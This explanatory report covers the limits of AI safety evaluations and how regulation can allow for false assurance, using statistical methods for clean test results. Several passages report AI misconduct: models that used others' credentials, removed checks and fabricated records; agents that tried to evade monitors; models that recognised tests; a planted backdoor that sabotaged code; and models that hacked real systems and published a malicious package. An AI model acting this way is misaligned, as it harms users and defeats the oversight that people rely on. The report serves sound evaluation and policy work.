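# False assurance from AI evaluations and how regulation can allow for their limits

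## What are AI evaluations, and how do rules use their results?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) run evaluations while training a model and again before releasing it. Government institutes and independent research groups run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which restrictions. Most of these decisions still rest on voluntary company policies. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of this practice by law.

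Testing is this important because a model gains its abilities by training on very large amounts of data, without engineers specifying each one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers learn what a system can do only when they test it, and sometimes not even then. Testing is also harder when a system has many uses. *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024) compares general-purpose models with an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. A tester can check the X-ray tool against its one purpose, but people may put a general-purpose model to thousands of uses that its developer never considered.

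### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, usually something dangerous. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. A system that answers them well has knowledge that might help someone cause mass harm.

A behaviour evaluation records what an AI system does when it could act in several ways. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, models carry out tasks on a computer. The share of misaligned outcomes (roughly, cases where the model did something its developers did not intend) fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

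A safeguard evaluation tests a model's protections: its training to refuse certain requests, the filters on its output, and the software that monitors for misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, these included attempts by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to evade or disable the monitors.

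A good result on one kind of evaluation can't replace a good result on another. A model can pass every behaviour test and still be able to write an attack on a power station for anyone who manages to remove its refusals. Developers also respond differently to each kind of result. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, they may restrict what a model will do for the general public if it looks very capable in hacking or biology, and may disclose the problem or postpone the release if it behaves badly.

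Benchmarks and red-teaming are two ways of testing AI systems, whatever the test is for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, which allows models to be compared. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system and adapt their attacks to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of both methods. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's red-teaming relies on AI agents with a large computing budget to search for failures, and that these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. A fixed set of tasks would have caught these failures only if someone had thought of them beforehand. But red-teaming results depend on who is on the red team, how many rounds of attack they get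 and what access they have. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

An audit is a formal review against a set standard, modeled on financial audits, and can cover a company's staff and procedures as well as its AI systems. Practitioners use the word inconsistently. The experts Jones consulted differed on whether audits are a type of evaluation or evaluations a type of audit, and OpenAI calls its red-teaming agents auditors.

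### From a test to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart describe how a developer usually gets from a test to a decision. The process is easier to follow with one example in mind, such as the worry that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm and by which steps. Here it might be a person without laboratory training who asks the model for instructions and for help when an experiment fails. The rest of the evaluation depends on the assumption that the evaluators have thought of every route that matters. This assumption could hold for human attackers if the evaluators know the field as well as the attackers do, though some attackers may have a state behind them. It is much harder to defend for a system that acts on its own, since the system may notice routes that no human has.

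Evaluators can't responsibly let a model help build a pathogen to see whether it can, so they use a proxy task, such as questions about laboratory methods. They infer that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail to help build a pathogen. That inference is valid only if the harm requires skill at the proxy task. If there is another way to cause the harm, a low score proves little. A high score is also inconclusive because, as Jones remarks, it shows that the system has stored some knowledge but not whether anyone could apply it.

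The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out everything the model can do through better prompts, extra tools or further training. They then infer that nobody else will get more out of the model than they did. Barnett and Thiergart consider this inference defensible for misuse if the evaluators have an advantage, such as a copy of the model without safety training when the public gets only a monitored version. For harm that a model might do autonomously, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify claiming that they have.

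Evaluators turn the model's answers into a score and infer that it reflects the ability being tested, not the format of the test. Anthropic cautioned against taking this for granted in a November 2026 research post, which Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company wrote that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open, and even on how the answer options are arranged.

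The developer compares the score with a threshold, a level set in advance at which it believes serious danger begins. This assumes that danger doesn't begin at a lower level. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

The last step is to decide what precautions the results call for. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 required stricter security and deployment standards for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic activated the level 3 precautions without strong evidence. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concluded that the existing tests did not give strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop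 bioweapons, only that the risk was plausible. Epoch AI nevertheless judged the precautions largely justified.

I think the reason this works is easy to miss.

Anthropic concluded that it could not exclude the danger and should protect against it, and that conclusion depends very little on the test. If the scores had been low and Anthropic had concluded that the model was safe to release without the extra protection, that conclusion would have been justified only if the threat model, the proxy, the elicitation, the score and the threshold were all sound. If each of the five is 90% likely to be sound, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are is about 59%. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers usually don't state this last inference, from a failed proxy task to a safe model.

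### Three uses of a result

Laws, company policies and voluntary agreements use evaluation results in different ways. The most familiar use is to trigger duties. Developers make "if-then commitments" to take certain steps if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level requires security controls and safeguards. If a model reaches "Critical", the company halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

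Results also serve as evidence of compliance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess them for large-scale risks, and a developer can use its evaluations to show that it did so. Outside evaluators can supply similar evidence of compliance with a voluntary pledge, such as the one six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

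The last use of evaluation results is to justify leaving out a safeguard. Company policies often do this. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, applies only basic safeguards to models at its lowest risk level and may release them as open source; real-time monitoring and prompt filtering start one level up. Microsoft requires further review and mitigation for models it rates "High" or "Critical", and can release lower-rated models under its ordinary programme. Barnett and Thiergart expected that regulation might work in the same way, with developers arguing that a system is safe because it lacks some capability.

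A rule that triggers a safeguard often also works as an exemption. "Add monitoring if the model reaches level two" also means that a model scoring below level two does not have to be monitored. The consequences of a wrong test result depend on the kind of error and on how the rule uses the result. After a false alarm, the developer has a safeguard it did not need, which costs money and annoys users, so it has every reason to test again and correct the error. A misleading result in a compliance file makes the developer look better than it should, but any safeguard the rule requires separately stays in place. When a clean result removes the safeguard, a missed danger leaves the system that needed protection without it. If monitoring was among the safeguards left out, the people who might have noticed the mistake have also lost their means of noticing it. And if the developer has published the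 model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them.

The developer also has a commercial interest in a result that raises no safety concerns, because extra testing and protection can slow it down relative to less cautious competitors. This interest would matter less if companies explained their reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, even though the results often look like strong performance.

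### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that exceeds what the evidence supports. It can exist even when the system turns out to be harmless, because the evidence still did not justify that much confidence.

An imprecise test does not create false assurance by itself. On Epoch AI's reading, the biological tests behind Anthropic's decision were weak, but no false assurance followed because Anthropic drew only a modest conclusion that they could support and switched the precautions on. A precise test can mislead far more if readers conclude too much from it. Suppose a benchmark measures a model's knowledge of weapons to within a percentage point. A reader who takes a low score as proof that the model could not help an attacker has still gone beyond the evidence, and adding a thousand questions of the same type would not correct that mistake.

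Deliberate deception is a separate problem, in which a company knows its model is dangerous and misleads others by hiding the result. False assurance can also arise without deception. The evaluators may run the test properly, the company may report the score truthfully, and the regulator may read the report with care, yet all of them may still believe more than the test showed. Penalties for false statements do not prevent this kind of error.

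### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that an AI system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They trace the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by a shortcut. Second, even a valid score may not predict performance in real use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting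 a harmful request into the past tense.

Evaluators acknowledge this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how difficult it is to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. In the same report, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still counted evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both can be right, and a rule that excluded the tests would leave regulators with less evidence.

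Bengio and colleagues find that tests tend to overstate the ordinary usefulness of AI systems, which do better in controlled settings than in messy ones. But they fear that tests will understate dangerous abilities, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use. By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), described abilities and behaviours that undermine human control, including evaluation awareness, as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

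*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled safety warnings in a test and in comparable real use. Few people expected the result, which was that all six did worse in the test. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, apparently in part because the models often misjudged what the test was for. The sample was small, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, nobody could have known from the test scores alone whether they made the models look safer or less safe than they were in real use.

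## How much safety does a clean test result prove?

A clean result means that the dangerous capability or behaviour did not appear in the test. How much it proves depends on how many times the evaluators tried, and on how likely each attempt was to reveal a danger that exists. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause a suspected side effect. Reviewers who follow the guide ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

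### The rule of three

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, consists of 520 prompts that ask for harmful output. If a model refuses all of them, its true rate of harmful responses could be zero, but it could also be one in a thousand, in which case the evaluators may not have asked often enough to see a failure.

If a model produces harmful output at a true rate of p, a single trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n. A model with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. Evaluators who see no harmful output in n trials can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety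 signals*, regulators require drug companies to use this rule to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that nobody observed in a drug's trials.

For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If people sent the model a million requests of the tested kind every day, that rate would produce about 5,700 harmful responses daily. Most real traffic is innocent, however, and if only one in a thousand of those requests were of the tested kind, the same rate would produce five or six harmful responses a day. Both numbers are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Whether five or six a day matters depends on the harm, since a company could tolerate that many insults but not that many sets of working instructions for a nerve agent.

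### How far a clean result should shift belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much more confident a regulator should be after the test than before it, which the upper limit doesn't measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if its risk is acceptable. If the ratio is 1, the result was equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger a clean result is as evidence of safety.

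The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the same question about the system card for Claude 4 Opus, in which Anthropic reported its tests of that model. He asked whether the card would have looked any different if Anthropic had been testing a deceptive model with bad goals. He strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

Kaur usually sets the acceptable harm rate at half the dangerous one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. If p is the dangerous rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

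[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and learns that a model produced no harmful output on 520 prompts. If the model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, the ratio is about 0.07, and the regulator's probability that it has the higher, dangerous rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If it fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. The same result is much weaker evidence in the second case because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

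An evaluator can also choose the likelihood ratio first and solve for the number of trials. If τ is the ratio to reach (0.5 to halve the odds of danger, 0.1 to cut them tenfold), the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results for four harm rates, with r at one half.

| Purpose of the clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
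| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a model with this harm rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

At a harm rate of 1%, then, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is dangerous, and 458 cut them tenfold. Both figures assume the alternative is a model that fails half as often. That comparison is demanding because a model that fails 0.5% of the time would also usually fail at least once in 458 prompts. If "acceptable" meant a model that never fails, 230 clean prompts would be enough for the tenfold cut. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, a figure that involves no comparison with a safer model. AdvBench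 is long enough for all of these tests.

The shift in the odds that a regulator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The test must cut those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

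Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on the number of trials evaluators can run. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials can't halve the odds that a model is dangerous. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass such a test 37% of the time, yet would fail about ten times a day if it received a million relevant requests daily. Kaur does not claim that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is this rare, because the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. But if a category of harm does fall below that 1.4-in-100,000 boundary, she thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

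### What these numbers assume

All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its near-copies. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to around 2%. Kaur cautions that this is only a first approximation, but any positive correlation between such responses makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

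Developers can also be unclear about what they are counting. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

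The calculation also holds only if the test prompts resemble what the model will face in use. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures elsewhere, since every failure could come from a type of request the set barely covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but nobody can check because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists.

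Finally, the harm rate depends on how evaluators score the responses. A judge who also counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, and that alone can move a category across Kaur's boundary from unworkable to workable.

Readers rarely get the information they need to check any of this. Kaur reviewed nine published disclosures from AI developers and found only one measurement that gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between related prompts. Academic practice is not much better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

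### Why a more discriminating test helps more than a longer one

A better test can bring out harmful output that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to lower the odds as much, if dangerous models gave harmful output on one prompt in a thousand and acceptable models on one in two thousand.

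A red team's skill at breaking models isn't enough to make its failure strong evidence of safety. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failure is mostly bad luck and lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. Five such failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. Developers often report an attack success rate, which is at best the success rate against dangerous models. Without the rate against acceptable models, nobody can tell the two kinds of campaign apart. Kaur chose all these percentages for illustration and did not measure any real red team.

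An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adjusted to the last reply, has run one campaign. Counting each message as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for someone to misuse her formula in the evaluator's favour.

Evaluators can learn how often a test detects dangerous models by trying it on a model they know to be dangerous, which scientists call a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. If the model under test behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, the detection rate on the positive control will overstate how well the test works on that model.

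### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur points out that for common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. She writes partly to oppose the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

A model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would produce two or three. A single failure is fewer than expected from either model, so it also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would. By Kaur's formula, a single failure favours the more dangerous hypothesis only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%. The clean result is still the stronger evidence down to about 0.13%, and below that the failure is stronger. At a dangerous rate of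 0.01%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

Kaur's counterpoint holds for harms common enough that a test would be likely to find them. It is little help with rare catastrophes, or with whether a model can do something at all. One failure that evaluators can reproduce nearly proves that the model can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Hidden dangers and Bayes' rule

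The danger discussed so far is harmful output that turns up at random across many prompts. Other dangers come from a flaw that the model either has or doesn't have, and that shows only in certain situations. If the evaluation doesn't include those situations, another thousand questions of the same type add almost no evidence that the model is safe. For these dangers, what matters is the detection rate, the probability that the evaluation as a whole reveals a danger that is really there.

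Suppose that 5% of models like the one under test have such a flaw, that the evaluation catches 70% of flawed models, and that it never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw. The evaluation catches 35 of them and misses 15, while all 950 sound models pass. That makes 965 clean results, of which 15, or about 1.6%, belong to flawed models. With a detection rate of 30%, the evaluation would miss 35 flawed models, and about 3.6% of the 985 clean results would be wrong. In general, if π is the probability of a flaw before the test and d is the detection rate, the probability that remains after a clean result is

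π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

At a 30% detection rate, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 3.6%, a small reduction for an evaluation that may have taken weeks. A developer could describe both clean results in the same words. Whether either probability is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be and which safeguards stay in place whatever the result.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who thinks 20% of such models are flawed should still put the risk at 7% after a clean result from the 70% test. False alarms affect the remaining risk much less. If the same test also flagged one sound model in ten, the risk after a clean result would rise only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

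Repeating the evaluation helps only if the second attempt could catch what the first one missed. Clean results from two independent evaluations, each with a 30% detection rate, would lower a 5% chance of a flaw to about 2.5%. If both evaluations leave out the situation in which the flaw appears, the second clean result doesn't lower that chance any further. For the same reason, a developer can't safely multiply the miss rates of ten tests that one team built from one set of ideas.

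### How could anyone know the detection rate?

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to deliberately train a model to misbehave, audit it as if it were a normal model, and see whether the audit catches the misbehavior. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company had run four such exercises by April 2026. Its auditing methods succeeded in the first three but found nothing in the fourth, in which the model put bugs and flaws into code only after several sessions of work with the same external memory file.

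Three successes in four exercises suggest a detection rate of 75%, but with so few exercises the usual 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of a flaw could therefore end up with one between 0.03% and 4% after a clean audit. Even that range assumes that the four exercises repeated a single test, when they involved different models and auditing methods, and Anthropic had worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find in only one of the earlier exercises. When the company ran its auditing software without human help on ten models with odd behaviours, the software identified seven.

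The bigger difficulty is that researchers choose the flaws they plant, and a real flaw may be of a different kind. Anthropic expects audits to be better at finding a model that pursues bad goals consistently than one that misbehaves only in narrow circumstances, because more situations would reveal the first. A single detection rate for "misalignment" would average flaws that auditors almost always find with ones they almost never find.

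Anthropic sees the failed exercise as consistent with its existing view that an audit may miss behaviour that seldom or never occurs in the situations it covers. The company's other protections included monitoring software, which detected the planted behaviour, and checks on training data, which flagged the data used to create the flaw. None of Anthropic's current internal uses would have triggered the flaw, so a real model with the same problem would have done no harm this way until someone introduced a new tool or way of working. That is not very reassuring, because the company changes its tools all the time, and Anthropic itself names such changes as the main remaining source of this risk.

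Developers can also test whether a model could hide a flaw if it tried. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could keep secrets and carry out a hidden side task while doing its assigned work. The model occasionally completed the side task unnoticed. Anthropic took this as moderate evidence that its audit would have exposed a consistently misaligned model. But this is also a clean result, so we need to know how often these tests would detect a model that can hide its flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests did not closely match the situations it worries about and that the model might have deliberately underperformed.

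Anthropic gave three possible explanations for its clean assessment: Mythos Preview had no unknown dangerous tendencies, it had hidden them, or the assessment had not brought them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. The company judged the first explanation significantly more likely, with "moderate confidence". This conclusion is much more careful than "the model passed", and it also draws on evidence beyond tests, above all the company's monitored internal use of the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards. A one-day review is unlikely to detect problems that take longer to appear.

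Known real incidents can replace planted flaws as a test of whether a search finds what it should. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents gives the second search's clean result some weight that the first search lacked. But four incidents are a small control sample. By the logic of the rule of three, finding all four is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones.

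The incidents also exposed a gap in the tests Anthropic had run before releasing its models. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this recklessness before, but wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

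When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A single run in the right situation would probably have exposed the behavior that the pre-release audit missed. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs. Anthropic has since added exercises like this to its pre-release testing and thinks other gaps likely remain.

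## Why can a dangerous AI system pass its tests?

An AI system that completes a task in a test has proved that it can do the task. If it fails, the evaluators learn only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. A better prompt, a new tool or some further training may turn the failure into a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe tests as setting a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

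Suppose evaluators try ten ways of getting a model to do a dangerous task, and the best one works in about 20% of attempts. The best possible method would work at least that often, but the results don't show whether it would work 25% or 95% of the time. Running the same ten methods a thousand more times would measure the 20% more precisely, but it still wouldn't show how often the best possible method would work.

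Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from that set. Real attacks can involve other tasks, though, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that performance in real settings may be significantly higher. They conclude that security measures must at least cover the abilities a model has demonstrated, and that nobody can be certain how much further those measures should go.

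A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may look safe too. But models can pick up skills from material they are given during a task, which researchers call in-context learning, so an attacker who pastes in the right manual might supply what the model lacked in the test.

### Outdoing attackers and finding the true limit

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators need to get at least as much out of it as any attacker will, even if that is less than the most it could ever do. Suppose the best attacker could make the model succeed at a harmful task 30% of the time and the evaluators have reached 35%. An undiscovered method that would reach 90% matters for misuse only once an attacker discovers it, so the evaluators have to stay ahead of attackers for as long as people can use the model.

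Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could meet this standard in principle, but that current evaluations do not. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not be able to outdo a state, and they can't easily find out how good a state's specialists are because that information is classified. A state has little reason to put much effort into a model that is no better than its own staff, but it has more reason once the model offers something new or makes attacks much cheaper. Any advantage the evaluators have, such as a version of the model without safety training, disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

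Anthropic has tried to measure whether it is ahead of attackers. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. This is the right kind of comparison for misuse, although Anthropic judged the result itself and may face more capable attackers than bounty hunters. It set the goal partly because it expected to need protection against state-sponsored teams.

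If the worry is that a system will cause harm on its own, evaluators have to bring out its abilities at least as well as the system could use them itself. The system might do this far better than any evaluator can, so repeated failures to get it to do something dangerous can't show that evaluators have found its limit.

### Threats nobody thought of

Evaluators test for dangers they have already thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that humans have missed. Evaluators wouldn't test for such a threat because they wouldn't know it existed. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to grow if AI systems take over much of AI research, because the people who choose the tests may no longer understand what the systems are doing.

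An item missing from the list can also be ordinary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Even a good test of the filters would have missed this gap, because it would measure only how well they handle the messages they receive. Finding the gap required someone to check which messages never reached the filters.

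### Proxy tasks that measure the wrong thing

Evaluators who have the right threat in mind may still choose a poor proxy for it. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about his work with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud lists some typical proxy tasks, such as persuading a person to give $20 to charity or judging whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Developers want to use such results to argue that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, which he calls a very hard claim to support. A model that can't persuade a stranger to donate $20 in one conversation might still manipulate someone who confides in it every evening for a year.

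Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) discusses the same weakness in tests of behaviour, which often count how many harmful requests a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but turn away people who need support and a referral to human help. Ryan quotes the company's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". The evaluators have measured refusal, which is easy to count, instead of what they care about, which is whether the response makes harm more or less likely. Anthropic recommends that developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

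A model's answers to single questions are a poor guide to how it handles conversations. In an example from the post that Business Standard describes, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. This makes a large difference to the score, because if a model mishandled 2% of messages at random, about 18% of ten-message conversations would contain a failure. Users who push a little further with each message would probably cause failures more often than that.

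Scoring can also miss dangerous behaviour that the test did bring out. Developers often use a second AI model to grade the responses, and Anthropic notes that such a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. It advises developers to check their AI graders against human experts. A model may also have seen the test questions during training and recognise them, in which case a good score reflects memorised answers, so Anthropic recommends using new and varied questions.

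### Weak elicitation

The best-known example of weak elicitation is from 2024. CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, included tasks in which a model had to exploit buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, succeeded on 5% of these tasks. Barnett and Thiergart report that it reached 71% on its first attempt when Google's Naptime project gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With several attempts per task, it reached 100%. A developer who had set the danger level at 50% would have wrongly cleared the model based on the first result.

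Developers now train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart thought this might make future models less dependent on special scaffolding, though they were very unsure. Safeguards can now also hide a model's abilities. When outside testers tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its safeguards flagged many ordinary science questions as risky. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it fell to 55.56% and 94th place. The lower score may fairly describe the product that most people can use, but it greatly understates what the model knows, and so what someone who got past the safeguards could obtain.

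Evaluators could estimate a weaker kind of upper bound by recording how a model's score rises as they spend more time and money on elicitation, then forecasting what an attacker with ten or a hundred times their budget would achieve. The forecast would be a probability and could be wrong, but it would be more useful to a regulator than knowing only that the model failed at a task. It would work best for abilities that improve smoothly with effort, and the jump from 5% to 71% shows that some don't. It also wouldn't cover what a system might do by itself.

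### Test conditions unlike real use

An accurate test score can still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how well language models help people with medical questions. When the model received a case written by doctors, it gave the right diagnosis 95% of the time. When patients talked to the model, only 34% could identify their condition afterwards, and they did no better than people without a model. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses this result.

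Raman and colleagues divide the 61-point gap into three parts. They attribute 12 points to patients describing their symptoms less completely than doctors do, and 19 to the change from a single question to a conversation. They attribute the remaining 30 to what patients do with the answer. If a model correctly suspects appendicitis and the patient dismisses the advice, the patient is no better off than with a wrong diagnosis. Better benchmarks could therefore address at most about half of the gap. To learn about the rest, researchers have to observe people using the system.

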